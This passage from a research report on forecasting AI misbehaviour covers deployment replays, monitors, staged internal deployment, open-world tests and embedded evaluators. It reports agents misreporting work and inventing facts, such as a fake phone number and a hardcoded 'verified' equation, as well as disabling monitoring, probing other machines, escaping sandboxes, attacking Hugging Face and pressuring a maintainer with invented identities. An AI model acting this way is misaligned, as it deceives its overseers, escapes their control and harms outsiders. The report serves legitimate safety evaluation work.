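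Here $N$ is the number of real responses and $K$ is how many of them show the behaviour. Lower scores are better. The table shows some of the forecasts, as rates per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | Real rate for GPT-5.4 | Deployment simulation | "No change" (GPT-5.2's rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 |
| Claiming unfinished work is complete | 259.1 | 281.2 | 256.0 |
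| Misstating or inventing tool results | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 |
| Hateful content | 39.0 | 25.1 | 17.9 |
| Using the browser as a calculator | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 |

Common behaviours have the most influence on the average score, and one of them, made-up facts, decides the result. Deployment simulation forecast it poorly and would come out ahead if it were left out. But the method would be much further behind without its very good forecast for tool results, so the comparison is closer to undecided than to a defeat.

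Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where it mattered most, with a smaller error than the "no change" forecast on eight of the eleven behaviours that changed by at least a factor of 1.5. But nobody knows before release which behaviours will change that much. Selecting them afterwards also puts the "no change" forecast at a disadvantage, because by definition it is wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 on all of them.

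The researchers registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and registered a second set on April 20, after the release but before they looked at the real rates. After looking, they found and corrected two errors that had both favoured their method. With these corrections, the simulation's rate forecasts still beat those from the difficult prompts on six of nine behaviours (p = 0.047), but the researchers say this result should not count as confirmatory.

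### The largest miss

The worst forecast was for what OpenAI calls *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. OpenAI forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate was 11.0, so OpenAI had forecast a drop of about 85%, but the rate roughly tripled.

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay openings from its own conversations. This lets them split the error into two factors:

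$$\frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4 \to 5.2)} = \frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}$$

The first factor compares GPT-5.4's real use with a replay of that use, so, apart from chance, it reflects flaws in the simulated environment. The second keeps the model and environment the same and changes only the openings, so it reflects changes in users' requests and the conversations leading up to them.

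With a perfect environment, the largest error for any behaviour would have been about a factor of 2.5. The environment must therefore account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator hacking error (21 divided by 2.5). The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated responses with different software from the kind ChatGPT uses, a problem they have since fixed. Errors from the environment can also partly cancel errors from other sources, so one accurate forecast doesn't prove that the simulation is good.

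If the environment distorts two models' behavior in the same way, comparing their simulated results removes much of the error. OpenAI made this comparison in its system card for GPT-5.6, the safety report it published with the model, and forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would falsely claim to have completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. But it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation so much since making them. Under Step 5, a company must keep running its old measurements even after it has found better ones.

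Williams and colleagues know of only one significant new kind of misbehaviour in this period, calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. They report that their audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 would have caught it before release, but they ran the audit after release. The behaviour was also unusually common in GPT-5.1, so the result doesn't show whether the audit would find something rarer.

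### Whether a model recognises a replay

Because the openings are real, a replay should contain few of the clues that reveal an audit. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 full transcripts and asked whether each came from real use or a test. It classified 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of replayed ones as tests. For traditional evaluations, including coding and mathematics benchmarks and alignment tests, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%. Many of these were recognizable from exam-style questions or requests for a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

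GPT-5.2 also rarely brought up testing unprompted. Its reasoning mentioned an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replayed ones, compared with 26.8% of runs in a set of tests for scheming. In an online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one commenter suggests that the replayed figure is lower than the real one because a replay without simulated tools may contain fewer tool errors and unexpected file changes, which can make a model suspicious.

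The test was easier than it could have been because GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations. With a new model, the earlier replies would be in another model's style, and the EvalDetectBench study found that a transcript's source affects whether models judge it to be real use. GPT-5.2 also judged the transcripts one at a time. Comparing each replay with the original response might have revealed smaller differences.

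### Replaying the work of coding agents

An agent's next response may include a long series of commands whose results depend on the state of files, networks and other systems when the session was recorded. Rebuilding those systems can be impractical, and letting an unreleased model use the live ones could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model supply the tool results, as in an automated audit, but gave it records to work from.

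They used about 120,000 trajectories from OpenAI employees' coding work with Codex. GPT-5.4 had produced the originals, and GPT-5.5 redid the final turn, meaning everything the agent does after the user's last message. GPT-5.4 simulated the tools with four aids:

- The original trajectory. When the new agent runs the same command as the old one, the simulator can return the recorded result, including failures such as a lost connection.
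- The codebase as it stood at the time, in a container. The simulator can run commands there if they need nothing from outside.
- A database of tool calls and responses from other sessions, which shows what each tool's output usually looks like.
- Read-only access to network services, so the simulator can look up what a request would probably have returned.

A judge model then saw the shared opening and two versions of the final turn, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% when the simulator had all four. Each aid seemed to help on its own, and the benefits added up.

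This win rate is much higher than in Ahlqvist and colleagues' coding audits. But the judge had fewer clues here, because both versions followed the same real opening and ordinary request. The researchers had also spent eight rounds improving the simulator and the judge against each other. When OpenAI later replayed work with GPT-5.6 Sol and used that model as the judge, the simulated version won 42% of the time. Newer models may be better at spotting the simulation, but the trajectories had also changed.

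A realistic transcript is useful for forecasting only if the agent also behaves as it would in real use. To check this, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own coding sessions. Its rates of misaligned behaviour were similar in the replays and the real sessions, and OpenAI describes the differences as "just about" within the error bars.

#### Forecasts for agents inside OpenAI

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 reports an early use of the method. A monitor rated the severity of misbehaviour in each replayed turn from 0 to 4. Level 3 occurred in 0.01% of replays for both GPT-5.5 and its predecessor, and level 4 never occurred. GPT-5.5 showed more low-level misbehaviour than its predecessor, such as treating existing work as its own, ignoring limits on which code it could change, and acting when the user had only asked a question.

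Replays showed more level-3 actions for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5. OpenAI defines these as actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling a monitoring system. Monitoring of real internal use found increases of similar size. In one monitored case, the model changed a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation when it knew it had not. The script behind the claim had the known answer written into it.

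This is the best evidence so far that replay can forecast the behaviour of research agents, but the test has limitations. Some of the openings came from employees' work with an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model was already in use when OpenAI collected them. OpenAI also doesn't report whether it completed the forecast before it had the monitoring results.

The monitor may also underrate new kinds of misbehaviour. Staff had rated 21 real transcripts at level 3, and the monitor gave them at least a 3 in 97.6% of its readings. OpenAI then removed the relevant category from the monitor's instructions to imitate a new kind of misbehaviour. The monitor still rated 95% of level-3 cases at 2 or higher, but fewer than half at 3. OpenAI's reviewers mainly read transcripts rated 3 or 4 at the time, so they could have missed such misbehaviour even if it appeared in a replay.

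### Where replay breaks down on long projects

Suppose a company has the full record of its old agent's work on the training-recipe project and replays part of the third day with a new agent. The new agent inherits the old one's code, notes and failed runs. If the old agent left a bug, the new one may do worse than it would have on a project of its own. The replay also can't show whether the new agent would have damaged something on the first day.

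The inherited history could greatly affect how the new model behaves. In ChainSWE, agents fixed far fewer bugs when they started from flawed earlier work, and in the hedge-fund simulation, strong models picked up goal drift from a weaker agent's history. OpenAI reduces the problem by taking some openings from a pre-final version of the new model. But employees have to use that version first, so the forecast comes too late to protect them from it.

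A replay also ends after one response, so the researcher cannot react to it. Williams and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. That is reassuring for short conversations, but less so for a project of 100 responses, where one bad response may make another more likely.

Records of agents that work alone also offer few starting points. If every opening ends with a user's message, the record of an agent that receives one instruction and then works for two days can be replayed only from the beginning. A tester could instead cut the record in the middle of the agent's work, but then the new agent would again inherit a long history from the old one.

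#### When the new agent leaves the record

The original trajectory is less useful to the tool simulator once the new agent takes a different path. Suppose the new agent has a 5% chance at each tool call of leaving the recorded path for good. It would still be on the path in 60% of runs after 10 calls, but in only 8% after 50.

The other aids can fill some of the gaps. If the new agent edits a function, the simulator can run the tests in the container. But if the agent tries a different data mixture, there's no record of the resulting training run, and the container can't reproduce a day of training on a large cluster. The simulator has to make up the result, and the agent's next decisions will depend on it. A replay could still show whether the agent reports the made-up result honestly, but not whether trying that mixture was a good idea.

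The new model's departures from recorded behaviour may be hardest to simulate when they matter most for safety. OpenAI's earlier models usually gave up when the sandbox blocked them, so their records would contain little about what happens after a model has spent an hour trying to get out. The simulator would have to guess whether a particular exploit worked. Replaying each trajectory separately also leaves out contact between agents, so it could not have shown how the unauthorised message board would spread.

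#### When a better model gets different work

People give a more capable agent different work. Suppose overnight projects make up 1% of the old agent's tasks, and it misbehaves in 2% of them and in 0.1% of all other tasks. The overall rate is then about 0.12%. If the new agent is good enough that overnight projects make up 20% of its tasks, the overall rate rises to 0.48%. A forecast based on the old mix would be too low by a factor of four, even if it had the right rate for each kind of task.

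Companies could handle this example by forecasting each kind of task separately and adjusting the mix later, but they can't do this for projects that nobody gave to the old agent. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show that the method is robust to a sudden jump in what models can do. This is a serious limitation for research agents, because OpenAI's use of them more than tripled between June and mid-August 2026.

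How people use a model changes even while the model stays the same. In the chat data, the rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week within one model's release than between one model and the next. Changes to system prompts explain some of this, but the researchers think they should have used only the most recent conversations. OpenAI gave a similar caution about its replays for GPT-5.5, noting that both the traffic and its processing of that traffic drift over time.

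#### Rare failures

Random sampling finds common problems and misses rare ones. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance that it appears at least once in a replay of one million is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-7})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 1 - e^{-0.1} \approx 0.095$$

or about 10%. A clean replay is therefore what the company should expect even if the failure is real. For a 95% chance of seeing it once, the company would need to replay about 30 million conversations, and the grader would have to recognise that single case. OpenAI puts the practical limit in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages and still relies on adversarial tests for anything rarer.

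Testers can find rare failures more easily if they know which kinds of conversations are risky. Suppose that this failure occurs only within a particular 1% of conversations and that a classifier can identify them. The failure rate within that group is then one in 100,000, so a replay of a million of those conversations would almost certainly include the failure. The testers would divide the measured rate by 100 to get the overall rate. OpenAI has developed a sampling method called LASER that combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the most useful data for safety evaluations. However, this approach makes failures even harder to find in conversations that the classifier labels harmless.

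### Public conversations as a substitute for private records

Outside evaluators usually can't sample a company's private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested whether WildChat could substitute for them. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to release. The researchers had five recent OpenAI models write a new final response to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real use.

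The old conversations worked better than one might expect. For Williams and colleagues' three models, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. Replaying WildChat also identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.1 even showed calculator hacking at about the real rate in these replays, although the conversations are older than the behaviour. Individual forecasts were much less reliable. Across Sheahan and Carroll's five models, 95% of the forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate.

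WildChat did worst on the six behaviours that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents' work, which include false claims about tools and about finished work. They report errors about 37 times as large for these six as for the rest. That is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for all misaligned behaviour, so the size of the difference is uncertain. A large difference would not be surprising, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% are a single greeting.

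Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. A confident answer gives the grader little evidence of any doubt in the hidden reasoning.

Unlike private records, public data can help anyone compare different companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to look for any behaviour it judged misaligned. Eleven of the models also appeared in a published chart of Petri results, and the two rankings of those eleven were almost identical (correlation 0.97).

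The close match is odd because Petri's scenarios concentrate on serious misconduct, while WildChat consists mostly of short, ordinary chats. Both might measure a general tendency to behave safely. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest that Petri's overall score mostly reflects common faults, such as making things up or following instructions badly. If so, a good overall score would be weak evidence that a model won't sabotage research. The judge, itself an OpenAI model, may also have favoured OpenAI's models. Another OpenAI model gave nearly the same ranking, but it could have the same bias.

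For now, an outside institute can use public conversations to compare models on everyday faults, but it has no similar source for long research projects. Records of these projects contain unpublished ideas, private code and messages between colleagues, so companies have good reasons not to release them. Sheahan and Carroll want companies to help build open datasets of agents' work, with users' consent, and to check the datasets against private data.

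An institute could also write its own grading prompts and have the company run them on private records. The company would publish the forecast rates before the new model's release and the real rates afterwards, without disclosing any conversations. The institute would still have to trust the company's choice of records, unless its own staff could access them and draw the sample.

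## Testing models in real settings under supervision

Replays can only use work that people have already given to a model, so they can't show what a new agent would do with a week-long project that no earlier agent could have attempted. Testers have to give the agent that project to find out. Because the files, colleagues and websites involved are real, testers can't undo everything the agent does by deleting a folder afterwards, so they have to rely on supervision.

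### Staged internal deployment

In *staged internal deployment*, a company lets a limited group of staff use a new model, monitors what it does, and widens access only if the results are good. In the best-documented example, OpenAI paused and later restored access to the long-running model that had published its NanoGPT result against instructions.

These sessions are real work at full length, so the company doesn't have to extrapolate from 30-turn audits, but it still has to extrapolate from a small group of sessions to a larger one. By the rule of three, 500 sessions without a serious failure put the failure rate below 0.6% with 95% confidence. If the company then allows 5,000 sessions, it could still see about 30 failures. If each stage is $k$ times the size of the last, the next stage could have about $3k$ failures even if the last had none. Doubling access at each stage would limit this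 to about six. This assumes that early users resemble later ones, but people who know a model is new may watch it more closely and give it safer work.

Someone also has to notice each failure. When OpenAI's trajectory monitor pauses a session, the user decides whether to continue. The user knows the task best but may be in a hurry to see it finished. Monitors are also hard to test. In November 2026, UK AISI warned that the choice of attack policy (how the simulated attacker decides when and how to misbehave) can make these tests misleading.

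#### Tests built from incidents

OpenAI turned the failures it had observed into adversarial tests. It reports that when it improved the model's results on these tests, the model also behaved more safely in production. If the tests are representative, improvements on them should carry over to production in this way. But OpenAI gives no figures, and it added monitoring in the same period, which could explain part of the improvement.

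OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the internal environments in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI doesn't report how many environments it used or how often the monitor stopped harmless work. It also cautions that an agent may not repeat its bad action in a replay, because of randomness and flaws in the reconstruction. A replay without misbehavior may therefore mean only that the agent happened to act differently.

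Some of the missed actions look more serious than OpenAI rated them. In one case, an agent with many stuck processes issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on its machine. The command timed out before it did anything. In another, an agent noticed that a resource was missing and began exploring its user's other machines without a good reason. It also tried and failed to get into other employees' machines. If reviewers rate such actions by the harm that followed, the ratings will predict future harm poorly, because the same command might work next time.

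OpenAI published its account on July 20, 2026, and said it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since it began restoring access. Earlier that month, hundreds of its agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Those agents were running in an evaluation without the usual production safeguards, so the attack doesn't contradict OpenAI's statement. But every failure in the July 20 account involved one agent working alone, so a test built from those failures would probably not have shown how a plan can spread from one agent to hundreds.

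A company could measure this weakness with its existing records by building tests from one period's incidents and checking whether they would have predicted the next period's incidents. It could also keep an incident's central conflict, such as a project file that contradicts the user, and change everything else.

### Open-world evaluations

Outside researchers can get some of the same realism by giving an agent one long, real task and studying its logs. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, give five loose criteria for such tests: the setting is real, the task would take a person days or weeks, there are only a few tasks, people can step in when the agent gets stuck, and the evidence comes mainly from reading logs. The shadow evaluations, in which agents spent six days on research questions from unpublished papers, fit most of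 these criteria.

#### Publishing an app

In the team's first case, an agent had to build a simple app and get it into Apple's App Store. Kapoor and colleagues kept the coding easy because they wanted to test whether the agent could handle security certificates, a public privacy policy, compliance forms and human reviewers it did not control. They used Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw and gave it a virtual Mac and its own email, GitHub and Apple developer accounts. Setting this up took about eight hours of staff time and $50. The team also did two dry runs that never contacted Apple's submission system.

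The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in 45 minutes, and it appeared in the App Store after ten days. The run cost about $1,000, of which development and submission accounted for about $25. Most of the rest was spent checking every five minutes whether Apple had approved the app. The agent needed one avoidable intervention, when it couldn't find login details that the team had already given it.

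A pass-or-fail benchmark would have recorded a success, but the logs showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers instead of asking for the real one. Apple approved the app anyway, and the team did not notice the false number until later. The app also had a sound switch that didn't work.

The team had told the agent that this was an evaluation and that they would count unnecessary requests for help. This may have encouraged the agent to make up a number, although the team had also said some requests were fine. Kapoor and colleagues think hiding a test from advanced models is increasingly futile, and they argue that success proves capability whether or not the model knew it was being tested. Their argument holds for capability but not for alignment, since an agent that knows about the test may behave better or worse than one that doesn't.

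#### One run in depth

One success shows that an agent can do a task but is weak evidence of how often it would, since even an agent with a 5% success rate will sometimes succeed on its first attempt. To show with 95% confidence that the agent succeeds at least 90% of the time, the team would need 29 successes in a row. At $1,000 each, these runs would cost $29,000, and doing them one after another, with a ten-day wait for each, would take more than nine months. Running them all at once would save time but would send Apple's reviewers 29 unwanted apps. Kapoor and colleagues accept that such tests can't rank agents, because one agent's results may vary more between runs than results differ between agents.

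Although the sample is small, testers learn how the agent reached its result. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) warn in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that shortcuts and flaws in a benchmark can raise or lower a score without any change in ability. UK AISI, for example, found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. However, the logs of one long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, so even a careful review will miss things.

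Two of the other cases in Kapoor and colleagues' survey are closer to laboratory research. In one, Andrej Karpathy set up agents to improve the training of a small language model through five-minute experiments. In two days, they cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's level by 11%. The project had an automatic score, as did the test version of the training recipe.

Dimitris Papailiopoulos and his collaborators gave Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex a less familiar problem, which was to train a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to work as a general-purpose computer. Working alone, both agents failed and tried to pass off shortcuts as solutions. With human guidance, Claude Code succeeded, and its network solved multi-step computations not seen in training. This is some evidence that guidance might also have helped in the shadow evaluations. But the more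 a person helps, the harder it is to tell how much of the success is due to the agent. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask testers to record when, why and how anyone stepped in.

### Realism against containment

The App Store agent submitted its app for review on its own but needed the team's approval to release it. Agents with more freedom have caused more trouble. In AI Village, a long-running project where several agents pursue open-ended goals, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails.

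The most serious incident at a public institute happened during UK AISI's comparison of two simulated networks in July 2026. The institute gave the agents live internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full abilities. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol.

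Agents acted outside the test in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) and one of Sol's 35 (3%). These percentages are not reliable estimates of each model's tendency to do this, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts and materials it had left online. Testers can't reset the internet between runs as they can a simulation, so live access can make the measurements unreliable as well as cause harm.

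In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute called this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but it says that in several cases the outcome depended on people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

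The institute had deliberately allowed the connection, so the agents did not break out of their sandboxes. Its staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had begun three days earlier, on July 25. They discovered it through general security monitoring because nobody had built a monitor for the evaluation itself.

It is also unclear whether the agents thought they were in a test, even though they had live access. The institute can't yet say when the main agent understood that its actions were real, and calls the evidence mixed. An agent that has just been attacking a simulated network has some reason to think that everything else it encounters is simulated too.

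Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's Claude models reached the open internet from cybersecurity tests that the company had meant to seal off, then got into outside organisations' real systems. METR is investigating. Anthropic believed that its agents had no way out, whereas the UK institute knew about its internet connection but misjudged what its agents would do with it. Checking before each run that the tests are isolated from the internet would help with Anthropic's problem but not the institute's.

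Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that some commentators wondered whether the developers' disclosures were publicity stunts to show how powerful their models were. The UK incident makes this less plausible, because a government institute has no model to sell and the incident was embarrassing for it.

UK AISI now plans to require a justification for internet access instead of allowing it by default. It is adding detailed network controls, live monitoring that can block actions, and checks that each task has a permitted solution. Checking for a permitted solution would have helped only partly, because some agents broke the rules even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly.

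Each control can also make the test less like real work. The institute's September test of GPT-6 Astra was entirely simulated, which protected outsiders but made simulation awareness its main limitation.

One compromise is to keep the setting real but have a person approve any step that is hard to reverse, such as publishing, sending a message, deleting shared data or spending money. The approval step doesn't make the test unrealistic if the real workflow has the same one. But when the supervisor refuses an action, testers can't see what the agent would have done after taking it. In the training-recipe project, a tester could let the agent read the shared codebase and launch small runs freely, but hold back its changes to the data-loading code until a colleague had reviewed them.

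### Who can run these tests

Anyone with $1,000 and enough time to read logs could repeat the App Store test, but outsiders can't repeat a staged internal deployment, because only the company has the model, the staff who use it and the record of what went wrong. The company's record may be much longer than the public one. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is an allegation, but outsiders can build tests only from the incidents they know about.

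Outside institutes have usually tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Risk also depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use, and nobody can test those procedures by querying a finished model.

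METR tried a closer arrangement early in 2026, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information. In September, Anthropic committed to *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. The table shows the arrangements Anthropic and OpenAI had announced by late November.

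| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff with employee-like access |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Narrow scope; needs approval to publish |
| Faculty, owned by Accenture | Anthropic | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | Anthropic pays for the work |
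| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run; monitoring | Access to model checkpoints, trajectories and monitoring records |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Whether internal alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks on site |
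| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Two of these projects directly address representativeness. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, and METR will look for failures in the training run that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. If the Transluce and Apollo pilots began when they were announced, Transluce's would finish around the end of December and Apollo's in March 2027.

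#### Access and secrecy

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that some safety-relevant information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so the company lets evaluators see it and publish their conclusions. METR still can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risk but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public.

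Redactions removed most of the key evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said publishing exactly what drives the acceleration could show others how to go faster. He also said the study began before the embedded-evaluator commitment and is separate from it.

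Even so, access produced a disagreement that the public would not otherwise have heard about. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

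Evidence from inside a company still needs careful reading. In informal polls and interviews, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Yet the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as a year earlier. Both figures could be right, since computing power and other limits also affect progress, but the polls alone would have suggested much faster improvement.

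OpenAI's arrangements have drawn more criticism. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have very narrow access, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

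The Slack restriction matters for judging research agents because, while a log shows what an agent did, staff messages may show that a result was wrong, that a colleague had to repair the damage, or that everyone already knew about a problem. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access.

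It is also difficult to keep evaluators independent, because the companies choose them. Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Nonprofits that fund their own work avoid this conflict but still depend on the company for continued access.

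### Safety cases before training runs

The assessments at OpenAI are also meant to support a broader argument, called a *safety case*. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe a safety case as a structured argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough for use in a particular setting. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to developing AI systems as well as releasing them, and counted training as part of development.

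OpenAI has since proposed safety cases for frontier training runs. In November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presented the outside assessments as a complement to these safety cases. The assessments are under way, but they cover models that OpenAI has already trained or is training now, so they don't yet show whether a safety case could justify starting a new run.

Making the case before a training run is harder than making it before a release, because there is no finished model to test. The company has to argue from earlier models, smaller runs and the strength of its safeguards. Any gap between tests and real work then adds to the gap between the earlier models and the new one.

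Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. A company could establish little of this before a training run. It could check its planned training tasks for rewards that encourage subversion. Until the run produced checkpoints, however, it could use only earlier models to test whether subversion can be elicited and whether the reasoning behind it is detectable. It could not assess the claim about internal use until staff had used the new model.

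A safety case written before training would therefore have to rest largely on the company's ability to notice problems and stop training. It could state which findings at a checkpoint would pause the run, who would decide to pause it, and what evidence would allow training to resume. Serious unauthorised communication became more common during one of OpenAI's training runs before the Hugging Face attack, so regular tests of checkpoints might have given some warning if the tests had let agents interact.
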